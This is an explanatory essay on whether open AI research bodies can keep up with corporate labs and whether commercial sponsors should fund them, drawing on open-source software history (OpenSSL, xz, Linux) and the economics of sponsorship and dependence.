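# Can an open AI research body keep up with corporate labs, and should companies pay for it?

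## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of writing to take in text and produce text, including computer code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to the best-known models, which customers use over the internet without getting a copy. Other developers publish models that anyone can download. Most of these developers are also companies, but a few are nonprofits, university institutes or public consortia whose purpose is to do AI research and give away the results.

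Those few are short of money. Building a competitive model takes thousands of specialised chips and researchers whom the large companies also want to hire, and donations and volunteers rarely cover both. Some people in the field want companies to make up the difference, as they already do for much open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, change and pass on). Others reply that a company that pays will eventually decide what the project builds and how long it lasts. Much of the dispute is about facts, such as what training costs, but part of it arises because people use "open" and "keeping up" in quite different senses.

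### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network of simple calculations controlled by billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, which predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off. After trillions of predictions, the result is a "base model", which has learned a lot about language and the world but is a poor assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

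Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer first trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then attempts tasks, and the developer rewards attempts that human raters prefer or that a computer can confirm are correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. This stage takes less computing but a lot more human labour than training the base model.

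Both stages use compute, or processing power, which people usually measure in chips, chip-hours or dollars. Running a finished model also uses compute, and newer "reasoning" models use more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The safety report estimates that the data, labour and compute needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

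Developers usually build each new generation of model from scratch, because weights fit only the network they were trained in. A developer who wants a larger network or a different internal design generally has to start again from random numbers and train on the whole collection of text again. The text, the code and the staff's experience carry over, but the weights, which were the expensive part, mostly do not.

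A developer can update a large model without repeating pre-training by fine-tuning it (a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples), and several releases in a row can share one base model. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, but since early 2025 progress has also come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers still train each generation largely afresh, so an open project that has paid for one good model still has to pay for the next.

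### Open weights and fully open

A model has *open weights* when others can download its trained parameters and run it, even if the developer withholds everything else. It is *fully open* when the developer also releases the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so that others can study and repeat the training.

The difference between open weights and a fully open model matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that someone with open weights can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. If a model solves a hard exam question, anyone with the weights can confirm that it does. But they need the training text to find out whether it included the question and its answer, and the checkpoints to see when during training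 the ability appeared. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, singles out Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as a model released with its weights, training text and checkpoints.

In everyday use, "open source" covers both kinds of release, and people have disputed the label for some time. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Developers can meet it without releasing their training data, but they must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

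The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called this definition terrible. He argued that the training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers keep the data secret makes no sense. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative says that data is not equivalent to source code, because practitioners do not necessarily go back to it when they modify a trained model. Both sides have a point, since they have different activities in mind. One can adapt a model without its training data but cannot repeat or properly audit its training, which is a large loss for a research organisation. This is why there is a separate term, "fully open", which is stricter than the Initiative's definition.

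Governments have stopped looking for a single line. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), the group of seven large industrial democracies, published a non-binding scale with four steps:

| G7 label | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use |
| Open Weights AI | The same, under an open-source licence |
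| Open Source AI | Also the training code, and the training data or, where sharing is impossible, a description of it |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Also the training code and the full training data |

"Open weights" in the broad sense takes in the two lower steps. "Fully open" corresponds to the highest, with checkpoints added.

Hardly any prominent model is fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Full openness is a stricter test than that definition, so none of the sixteen is fully open either. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, reached a similar result with a different sample and the G7's scale. Of the forty models with downloadable weights, half had a restrictive licence and half an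 open-source one, and none reached either of the scale's two upper steps.

Some fully open models do exist. Mozilla itself describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. RedMonk names two more, Ai2's OLMo and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, but says it left them out because they were not particularly competitive with the models in its sample. The counts therefore describe well-known, capable models. They do not show whether publishing everything holds a model back or whether the organisations that do so simply have less to spend.

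### Research bodies and companies that release models

An *open research body* is an organisation that exists to do AI research and publish it for anyone to use. It may be a nonprofit such as Ai2, a university institute, or a public consortium like the Swiss one. Most downloadable models come from other kinds of organisation. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and sorted their makers by country. Of the nine organisations it lists as American, eight are companies, including Meta (Llama) and Nvidia (Nemotron), and the other is Ai2.

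A research body differs from such a company in its purpose, which one cannot infer from a single release. Research bodies tend to disclose more. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their developers reveal, rates OLMo as much more open than Llama. But in his lecture slides *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) counts a model family from Hugging Face, a company, among those that come with data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron is a borderline case. Marcus calls it truly open source, while Lambert notes that Nvidia publishes a good amount of the data but not all.

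Users have more reason to expect another open model from a research body than from a company, because the two have different purposes. A company that publishes one model has not promised to publish another. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from a New York think tank, describes American open releases as "voluntary and one-off occurrences", which leave developers unable to plan around future ones. An open research body exists to publish its models, although it could still run out of money or change its mission.

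A company can also support open work without releasing a model of its own. A *commercial sponsor* is a company that gives money, compute or staff time to an open project that it does not sell. Meta acts as a developer when it publishes Llama, but it would be a sponsor if it gave chips to Ai2. A company's record in one role is only indirect evidence of how it would behave in the other.

### What "keeping up" could mean

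In the most demanding sense, an open body keeps up if it has a model at the *frontier*, the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time. Lambert asks for something close to this in *Towards American Truly Open Models* (2025), an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, where he calls for American open models to be "the best models in the world". Because the frontier moves and each generation largely requires new training, a body would have to do this repeatedly.

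A body could instead follow the corporate labs at a steady distance. The usual measure is the *open–closed lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it, which Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI both put at roughly four months. That figure only partly answers the question, because it tracks the best downloadable model, and companies make nearly all of the leading ones. Ai2 could fall two years behind without changing it. The gap in ability could also grow while the lag stays at four months, if progress at the frontier speeds up.

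Developers behind the frontier have one technical advantage over those leading it, because they can train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. Some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread the capabilities of frontier models to other developers, even when those models are closed.

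The least demanding sense of keeping up is staying close enough for research to remain relevant. A scientist who studies how models learn, or why they fail, needs a model that shows the behaviour she is studying and enough access to examine how it works, but it need not be the best in the world. How capable it has to be depends on the topic. In the same 2025 essay for Interconnects, Lambert observes that researchers working on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (post-training in which a computer checks the answers) had mostly used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was strong at mathematics and code. A fully open model too weak at those subjects would have been little use to them, however complete its documentation. For other questions, an older or smaller model may be good enough.

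The answer may differ for each sense. An open body might have no realistic chance of matching the frontier but still be able to do research that matters, at a small fraction of the cost. Whether it needs a company's money depends on which of these it is trying to do.

### The argument and the four positions

The case for commercial sponsors comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sustained development of open AI costs more than volunteers and donors supply.
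2. In software, companies filled that gap.
3. AI is like software in the relevant ways.
4. So open AI needs commercial sponsors.

The premise about cost is much more plausible if "keeping up" means matching the frontier than if it means staying useful to researchers. Users have not so far covered the shortfall. When Mozilla launched its first report in July 2026, it estimated that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative cites the same report in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) but gives 20% for use, with the same 4% for revenue. It also warns that the maintainers of widely used models may lack the resources to sustain them. By either estimate, open models earn little relative to their use. However, most of that use is of models from companies, some of which have other businesses to support them, so the figures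 are at best indirect evidence about a nonprofit's finances.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion is too strong. If companies filled the gap in software, and AI is similar, then companies *could* fill it in AI. The claim that open AI *needs* them requires a further premise, that nobody else will pay. The argument also starts from what the recipient lacks, so a defender of sponsorship still has to give companies a reason of their own to spend the money.

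There are four positions in this dispute. Defenders of commercial sponsorship say companies that benefit from open AI should pay for it, as they do for open-source software. Critics say sponsorship creates *dependence*, meaning that a funder's decision can redirect or end a project. Advocates of public funding want governments to pay. Schneier calls for a "public AI option", and *Enabling an Open-Source AI Ecosystem as a Building Block for Public AI* (Odrozek, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asks the G7 for funding and governance frameworks to support open datasets. A fourth group thinks open bodies should leave frontier AI to others and build what modest budgets allow, such as the speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, that Mozilla describes.

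In practice people combine them. Lambert's essay for Interconnects appeals to private companies, philanthropies and government agencies. The Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, has made a similar call for new partners from industry, academia and government, and the Open Source Initiative backs that call in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026).

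## The case for commercial sponsors, from open-source software

People who want companies to pay for open AI rely mostly on the history of open-source software. They argue that volunteers can start a project, and even get much of the world to depend on it, but that somebody has to be paid to maintain it for decades. The companies that use the software have the money and, on this view, a selfish reason to spend it.

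### OpenSSL and xz

OpenSSL is a library (code that other programs use) that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 security researchers disclosed a flaw in it that became known as Heartbleed. To confirm that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and receive that word plus whatever lay next to it in the other machine's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

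Reporters then discovered how few people maintained the code. Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation, OpenSSL's fundraising body, told the technology news site LinuxInsider that the project's developers were mostly volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere. Donations in the previous year had totaled less than $2,000, which he described as typical. The project had one full-time employee and needed about six, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. The programmers' magazine ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 a year would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time for more than half a million lines of code.

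The famous $2,000 figure covers only gifts. The foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, as Marquess explained in a post reproduced in *Economics of free software* (2014), though its total income had never exceeded $1 million in a year. Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software* put its income for the year before Heartbleed at about €700,000. But consulting customers pay for work on their own problems. ACM Queue described the foundation as essentially a consultancy that helped clients pass a US government test for encryption software. Hardly anyone was paying for the dull general work of reviewing old code and answering bug reports. In a passage carried by the Italian site Zeus News, Marquess wrote that his main developer could have earned far more from commercial clients if he had been willing to neglect OpenSSL. OpenSSL needed more money, above all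 money that wasn't tied to a customer's task.

Individuals responded to Heartbleed first. About two hundred people sent donations, which totaled $9,000 according to ITPro. Companies followed through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected software set up by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects and has many technology companies as members. The South African website xstore, in *Heartbleed finally results in some resources for OpenSSL* (2014), put the fund at about $4 million over three years, or roughly $1.3 million a year for all the projects it supported. This was a small sum for the companies involved but several hundred times what OpenSSL had been receiving in gifts. According to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the call for Werner Kochs everywhere*, the fund paid two of OpenSSL's key maintainers, Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov, and made possible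 the team's first meeting in 15 years. The title refers to the programmer who maintained a widely used email encryption program largely by himself.

Ten years later a different kind of failure occurred in xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2022 several people he did not know complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow, and urged him to hand over some control. Collin replied that he was struggling to keep up and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He gradually gave more responsibility to a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan. In early 2024 Jia Tan secretly added a backdoor to two new releases. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands remotely on many Linux systems. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024, before most users had installed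 the affected versions, because he noticed that logging in to his test machine took about half a second longer than it should.

Sponsors' advocates have good reason to cite both cases, but the two differ in how clearly money would have helped. More reviewers might well have caught Heartbleed, since the missing check was an ordinary mistake in a few lines of code, but they might also have missed it. Apple had plenty of money, yet only two months earlier it had disclosed a serious mistake in its own encryption code. In the xz case, a salary would have given Collin less reason to accept a stranger's help, and a second paid maintainer might have looked harder at what Jia Tan was adding. But an attacker prepared to spend two years earning trust could have tried the same with a paid team. A company employed the person who found the backdoor, although nobody had asked him to look for it.

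Neither project was about to close. By 2014, OpenSSL had existed for more than 15 years, and Marquess wrote that its developers kept it going out of pride in their craft and a sense of responsibility. Lack of money lowered the quality of the work, but users could not see this until something broke.

### Who writes the Linux kernel

The case that sponsorship works rests mainly on Linux. A Finnish student, Linus Torvalds, started its kernel, the core program that lets other software use a computer's hardware, in 1991. By 2017 Linux dominated nearly every market it had entered, including cloud computing, mobile devices and supercomputers, according to the *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, 2017). The project is still growing. Version 7.3, released in October 2026, contains a record 18,765 changes by a record 3,021 developers, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest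 kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

Paid developers make most of the changes to the Linux kernel. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, identifies as many contributors' employers as he can after each release. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026), he counted 14,251 changes. Developers known to be working unpaid made 4.2% of them, and developers whose employer he could not establish made another 11.7%. Paid developers therefore made between about 84% of the changes, if everyone in the unknown group was a volunteer, and about 96%, if no one was. The unknown group has been growing slowly, which Corbet links to a rise in first-time contributors, so the paid share may be some way below 96%.

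Unpaid work used to make up a larger share of the total. The Linux Foundation put it at 11.8% in 2014 and 7.7% in its 2016 report for the project's 25th anniversary. These figures cover longer periods than a single release, so they are only roughly comparable with Corbet's, but the decline is clear enough.

The people who decide which changes to accept are even more likely to have an employer. A kernel maintainer adds a sign-off to each change she passes on. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counts these sign-offs for the release before 7.0. Unpaid maintainers gave 1.6% of the sign-offs, and maintainers of unknown affiliation gave 3.1%. Meta's employees wrote only 2.6% of that release's changes but signed off 11.8% of those written by others, more than any other company's employees. Companies therefore also pay for the work of deciding which changes to accept, which a count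 of changes alone would miss.

No company comes close to paying for the kernel alone. Corbet identified 225 employers behind version 7.0, and the ten most active companies made just under half of the changes. An advocate of sponsorship for AI can therefore point to a very important open project that companies, including fierce competitors, have paid for over many years. Their reasons for paying need explaining, since any of them could use the finished kernel for free.

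### Why companies pay for something free

The best-known explanation comes from the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). They argued that programmers who seem to be working for nothing often get a delayed reward. Because anyone can read open-source code and see who wrote it, a good contribution shows their ability to future employers and earns the respect of their peers. An employee who writes equally good code inside a company has a harder time proving it to outsiders.

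For companies, Lerner and Tirole's explanation depends on complements. A *complement* is a product that sells better when another product is cheap or free. If a customer has $10,000 for a server and an operating system, and the operating system costs $2,000, she has $8,000 left for the server. If the operating system is free, she can spend all $10,000 on the server, and some customers who could not have afforded both will now buy them. A company that sells servers therefore gains when operating systems are free, even if it makes no money from them.

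The companies most active in the kernel have businesses that fit this account. The shares below are Corbet's, for version 7.0.

| Employer | Share of changes | What it sells alongside Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 10.8% | Processors |
| Google | 7.5% | Cloud computing, and services on Android phones, which use the kernel |
| AMD | 6.6% | Processors and graphics chips |
| Red Hat | 6.5% | Support and subscriptions for its version of Linux |
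| Qualcomm | 5.6% | Chips for phones |
| All other employers, and consultants | 47.1% | Various |
| Unknown | 11.7% | |
| Unpaid | 4.2% | |

Much of this work is also quite specific to the sponsor. When Corbet counted changed lines of code instead of separate changes, AMD came first because of its driver, the code that makes its graphics chips work with Linux. Customers would have less reason to buy the chips without the driver, so AMD would have to write something like it anyway. Publishing it in the kernel costs AMD little more, and others then help keep it working as the rest of Linux changes.

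The condition for paying is simple to write down. Suppose a company contributes an amount *c* to an open project, and the contribution raises its profit on the complement by Δπ. Contributing is worthwhile when

Δπ > *c*.

The extra profit is roughly the extra sales of the complement, Δ*S*, multiplied by the share of each extra dollar of sales that the company keeps as profit, *m*. The condition then becomes

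*m* × Δ*S* > *c*, or Δ*S* > *c* / *m*.

A company with a high profit margin needs fewer extra sales to justify the same gift. Lerner and Tirole applied similar reasoning to a company deciding whether to open-source a program it already sells. That company also has to count the profit it gives up on the program, so the release is harder to justify.

IBM is the standard example. In December 2000 its chief executive, Lou Gerstner, said it would spend about $1 billion on Linux during 2001. IBM sold servers, software and consulting. Its server lines ran different operating systems, but Linux could run on all of them. Linux also competed with the operating systems of two rivals, Microsoft and Sun. If IBM kept 25 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit (an assumption for illustration), then *c* / *m* was $4 billion, so Linux had to bring in at least that much in extra sales. This was a little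 under 5% of IBM's 2001 revenue of about $86 billion, which made the investment large but not reckless.

It is harder to tell whether the spending paid off. Early in 2002 Bill Zeitler, who ran IBM's server business, said the company had already recovered most of the money through sales of software and systems. But only part of those sales was profit. At the same assumed 25 cents of profit per dollar, $1 billion of sales would have returned only $250 million in the first year, and customers who bought a Linux server from IBM instead of one of its older systems added little or nothing. Still, the benefits continued for many years afterward, and IBM evidently remained convinced, because it bought Red Hat in 2019 for about $34 billion. Together, the two companies made about 8% of the changes in version 7.0.

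The billion dollars was also for IBM's whole Linux business, including its own products and marketing, and only part of it supported code that others could use. The figure therefore overstates what an outside project would have received from such a sponsor.

The condition also explains why OpenSSL got so little. Δπ is the profit that depends on the company's own contribution. If the project will continue without that contribution, Δπ is close to zero, however valuable the software is. Suppose a project costs $10 million a year and five companies would each gain $3 million from it. Together they would gain $15 million, so the project is worth having, but none would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 million and gains $1 million net. A company that expects the other four to cover the cost can contribute nothing and keep the full $3 million. Economists call this free-riding,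 and Lerner and Tirole accepted that it affects open source as well. Before Heartbleed, nearly every large user of OpenSSL was in this position.

Companies therefore pay most readily for work they need done in a particular way or that nobody else will do, such as AMD's driver, and least readily for general upkeep that helps everyone equally. Both tendencies would matter to an open AI body, because a chip maker such as Nvidia could gain from free models that run on its chips, while checking the training data for errors benefits no company in particular.

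### How much the software is worth

Advocates often add that companies can easily afford to pay more, given what they receive. Their usual figure is $8.8 trillion, from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, who started from data on which open-source packages companies use in their own software and on their websites. They counted the lines of code in each package, converted them into months of work with a standard software-engineering model, and priced those months at programmers' wages.

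Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that it would cost about $4.15 billion to rewrite all the packages once. They also estimated that if open-source software did not exist and each company had to write its own copy of every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. The second total is about 2,100 times the first because so many companies use the same code.

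The $8.8 trillion is therefore a replacement cost under the extreme assumption that every company would write its own version. If a popular package disappeared, most companies would buy a replacement from a supplier or share the cost of a new one, and some would do without. The figure also doesn't measure what anyone would willingly pay. The $4.15 billion is more useful to the case for sponsorship, because it suggests that the software is cheap to produce relative to the number of companies it serves. Even if the $8.8 trillion were a hundred times too high, the value would still be about twenty times the cost.

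Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also found that about 5% of the developers created 96% of the value, when they weighted code by how much companies use it. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) cites research showing that about 10% of the companies participating in OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, made 80% of the changes. A sponsor could therefore support most of the value by paying relatively few people, if it could identify them. Many of them already have an employer who pays for the work, though, so the concentration does not by itself show how much funding is missing.

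### AI software that companies gave away

Osborne's own research in that paper is closer to AI. He studied 43 AI software projects that companies and other organisations donated to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. Donating a project means transferring control of it to the nonprofit, which takes over matters such as funding, marketing and licences, while the developers still make the technical decisions. One of the 43 was PyTorch, which Meta created and which researchers widely use to build and train neural networks. The others were mostly less famous tools, from donors that ranged from start-ups to IBM, Samsung and Tencent.

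He read 40 of the presentations in which donors had proposed their projects and 37 of the blog posts that followed the donations. He also sent the maintainers a questionnaire, which 16 answered, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation staff. From these sources he listed 25 motives, which he classed as social, economic or technological and divided between individuals and companies.

The main finding is that companies gave up control of their software projects to gain other benefits. Outsiders hesitate to work on a project that one company owns, since the owner could change the terms or favour its own products. They have less to fear once the company transfers the project to a foundation, so more of them may use the software and contribute to it. The company can then spend less on development, and the software has a better chance of becoming an industry standard. Companies that sell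 products that complement the software have a particular interest in this transfer. After PyTorch moved to a foundation, for example, chip makers contributed more to it, according to a study by Yue and Nagle that Osborne cites.

This is good evidence that companies find reasons to support open AI software, but one of those reasons, reducing development costs, weakens the hope of more money because the donor is looking for others to pay. If every company involved had this aim, the project would gain members but not much work. Yue and Nagle found no net increase in activity in PyTorch's case.

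The push to donate sometimes came from developers rather than executives. Of the 16 people who answered the questionnaire, six said that developers had driven the decision, and two credited people who were both developers and managers, such as the founders of start-ups. In interviews, maintainers talked about their reputations, their careers and giving back to the open-source community, much as Lerner and Tirole would have predicted. Some reasons were more mundane. Two maintainers of Kedro, a tool for organising data projects, said that moving to the foundation let them use chat programs that their employer banned or was slow to approve. One developer donated his project, Ludwig, because he was leaving the company after a reorganisation and wanted his "baby" to survive.

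Osborne acknowledges most of the study's limits. He was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation, although he obtained separate funding and relied heavily on public documents. Companies write those documents to make a donation look good. No PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire, and the sample leaves out companies that considered a donation and decided against it. Osborne also warns against assuming that the findings apply to the release of AI models. His paper is therefore useful mainly for identifying motives, and much less for judging how common they are or how much money they would bring in.

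### Whether sponsorship keeps projects alive

Linux has flourished with commercial sponsors, but this does not show that they caused its success, because companies have good reason to choose projects that are already doing well. Linux was nearly ten years old and already used by many businesses when IBM announced its billion dollars. Individual developers also seem to attract money after they have succeeded. The Linux Foundation attributed the fall in unpaid kernel work to employers' demand for people with kernel experience, which means that skilled volunteers are soon hired. By that account, many of the developers now paid to work on Linux did their early work as volunteers.

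Projects that have lasted without much corporate money are the best available check on the claim that sponsors are necessary. The ideal test would give sponsors to a random half of a large group of similar projects and compare the two halves ten years later, but there is no such test.

Debian is the obvious example of a large project that has survived for three decades without one dominant sponsor. It is a complete operating system built around the Linux kernel, and volunteers have run it since 1993. No company owns it, and its developers elect their own leader. Donors provide money and equipment, but the project does not rely on a payroll of its own. It still produces major releases, such as Debian 13, which came out in August 2025 after more than two years of work and included more than 14,000 new packages (Brockmeier, 2025, in LWN's *Leading items*).

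Debian is an imperfect counterexample because its volunteers mostly collect, test and package programs that other people have written, including the kernel, where companies pay for the great majority of the work. Some volunteers also have employers who let them work on Debian because the company uses it. Without corporate money elsewhere in open-source software, Debian would have much less to package. Its record shows that an organisation can remain independent of sponsors while benefiting from work they pay for, but it doesn't show that nobody needs sponsors.

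Varnish, a smaller case, is a program that speeds up websites by keeping copies of their pages ready. Its lead developer writes on Vinyl Cache that a group of sponsors paid him about €90,000 a year. The program had about 90,000 lines of code, so it received roughly €1 per line. He was unhappy with the documentation and with how long he took to deal with bug reports, but the funding let him give the program steady attention. By his estimate, OpenSSL was three to five times as large, and its foundation's income before Heartbleed comes to between €1.50 and €2.60 per line. OpenSSL thus had more income for its size but worse problems. Lines of code are a crude measure, and encryption is harder to get right than most programming. Still, the comparison fits what Marquess had described, since most of OpenSSL's customers, unlike Varnish's sponsors, were not paying for the program's upkeep.

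Software projects can survive without sponsors, and the evidence that sponsorship helps them survive is weak. There is better evidence that it affects how much work gets done and how carefully. Volunteers probably could not have written and reviewed the more than 14,000 changes that went into version 7.0 of the kernel in nine weeks, and OpenSSL's two maintainers could work differently once somebody paid them to maintain it. For an open AI body that wants to stay close to the corporate labs, the amount of work matters more than survival alone.

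The timing of funding may be a greater difficulty for an open AI research body. Torvalds needed a personal computer and spare time to write the first version of Linux, and the large sponsors arrived after it had become useful to them. A body that trains large models has to find most of the money before it has anything a sponsor can use.

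## The case that sponsorship creates dependence

An open research body that needs most of its money before it has a model to show is in a weak position to bargain with sponsors. Critics of sponsorship start from this weakness, and the strongest version of their argument assumes that everyone involved is honest.

A company pays only while its extra profit, Δπ, exceeds its contribution, *c*, so a project that wants the money to continue has to keep that company's Δπ above *c*, whatever the project's own purpose. Suppose a chip maker gives an open lab $2 million a year and earns an extra $3 million because the lab's models run well on its chips. The lab now wants to spend half its time on small models for old laptops, but that would cut the chip maker's gain to $1.5 million, less than it contributes. The sponsor doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the lab's director can do the same calculation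 and drop the plan before any outsider hears of it.

This also makes dependence hard to study, because an outsider would see no interference from the sponsor and no complaints from the lab, whether the lab was dependent or completely free.

### Who holds the resources

Some critics think an open body depends on large technology companies whether or not it accepts their money. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known version of this argument. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) restates their argument that even a completely open model does not let outsiders take a meaningful part in AI while a few companies hold most of the capacity to train such models and the compute to run them. In *The Deceptive Fantasy Behind Llama 2 and Other Open Source AI*, an AI Now Institute interview, West explains why models like Meta's do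 not come close to being truly open.

If a sponsor ruins an open-source program, developers have traditionally been able to fork it, which means copying the code and carrying on independently. But people who fork an open AI model get only its weights, not the thousands of chips that the next generation will need, and they may have to rent those from the company they were trying to escape.

Companies lead AI research on several measures. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies' share of each year's ten largest AI models, averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On twenty benchmarks, companies had the leading result, alone or with universities, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*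 attributes the shift to companies' better access to data, computing power and skilled people. *From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, 2026) puts industry's share of "notable" models at more than 90% in 2025, up from around 60% two years earlier. "Notable" is a looser category than "largest", so the 60% does not mean that companies had lost ground since 2021.

According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), differences in compute, data and expertise create hierarchies even among developers who all publish their models.

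All this is good evidence of concentration, but it is an odd argument against sponsorship in particular. A lab that refuses every corporate gift must still buy or rent chips, probably from the same few firms, unless a government lends it a supercomputer. Those firms can also raise prices for paying customers or refuse to serve them. The argument counts against sponsorship only if a gift makes a lab more dependent than a purchase would, and critics describe at least five ways it might.

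| Route | What the sponsor gives | What it gains | What becomes harder for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Grants and awards | Research on questions it finds useful | Work that no sponsor wants |
| Hardware and cloud | Chips, cloud credits, engineers' time | Software that suits its products | Moving to another supplier |
| Withdrawal | A large part of the budget | Freedom to stop when its interests change | Planning beyond the current gift |
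| Hiring | Jobs at much higher pay | Skilled people and what they know | Keeping the staff who run it |
| Lobbying | Money and publicity | A respectable ally | Criticising the sponsor in public |

### Choice of topics

Tobacco companies showed that a sponsor can shape research by choosing what to fund, without changing anyone's results. Their Council for Tobacco Research claimed in 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's health effects. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, retell this history and ask whether technology companies could influence universities in similar ways.

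"The Grey Hoodie Project" lists the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and reports a search of their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies. Funding information was available for 149 of them, of whom 77, or 52%, had received such money at some point in their careers. The funding of the other 118 is unknown, so the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had taken company money, to 73%, if all of them had. When PhD funding, internships and past jobs are also counted, 84% of the faculty with a known record had some tie to the companies.

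Abdalla and Abdalla were most concerned about AI ethics researchers, whom one would expect to criticise the companies. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received company money. But the share was the same among all AI researchers whose funding they could establish, at 48 of 83. The companies may have been funding AI research in general, and these figures are not evidence that they sought out ethicists.

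The numbers also don't show what anyone would have studied without the money. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent, but argue that industry funding warps research regardless. They also admit they chose the tobacco comparison partly because it provokes a gut reaction, so it is best to judge their survey separately from the analogy.

The companies' role looks smaller in a larger study. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that thanked a company for funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The company figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder, and the count can miss donated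 compute and work by companies' own employees.

Company-funded papers were disproportionately influential. They had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The gap could reflect better resources, better-known researchers or more useful work, since companies also publish widely cited tools.

Gnewuch and Ruas also sorted the works that each paper cited by field, which is closer to what critics worry about. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in papers without funding. Company-funded papers therefore drew on a slightly narrower range of fields, but a difference of two percentage points from papers with other funding is weak evidence for the critics' case. Company-funded papers also cited one another more than other papers cited them, but this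 tendency was even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) warns that a few companies' power to set the agenda could put commercial interests ahead of wider social concerns. An open lab, for example, would probably find a sponsor for a coding model sooner than for a Māori speech model. There is evidence that the funding ties exist, but no one has measured how much they change anyone's choice of topic.

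### Ties to the sponsor's hardware or cloud

Companies often give *in-kind support*, which means chips, cloud credits or engineers' time instead of money. A lab would have needed these things anyway, so the gift can be very valuable. But code that engineers have tuned for one company's chips may later run slowly on another's, or not at all.

Suppose that moving to a new supplier would take *K* dollars' worth of engineers' time, and that the lab would then stay there for *T* years. Once the free credits run out, the old supplier can charge up to

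*K* / *T*

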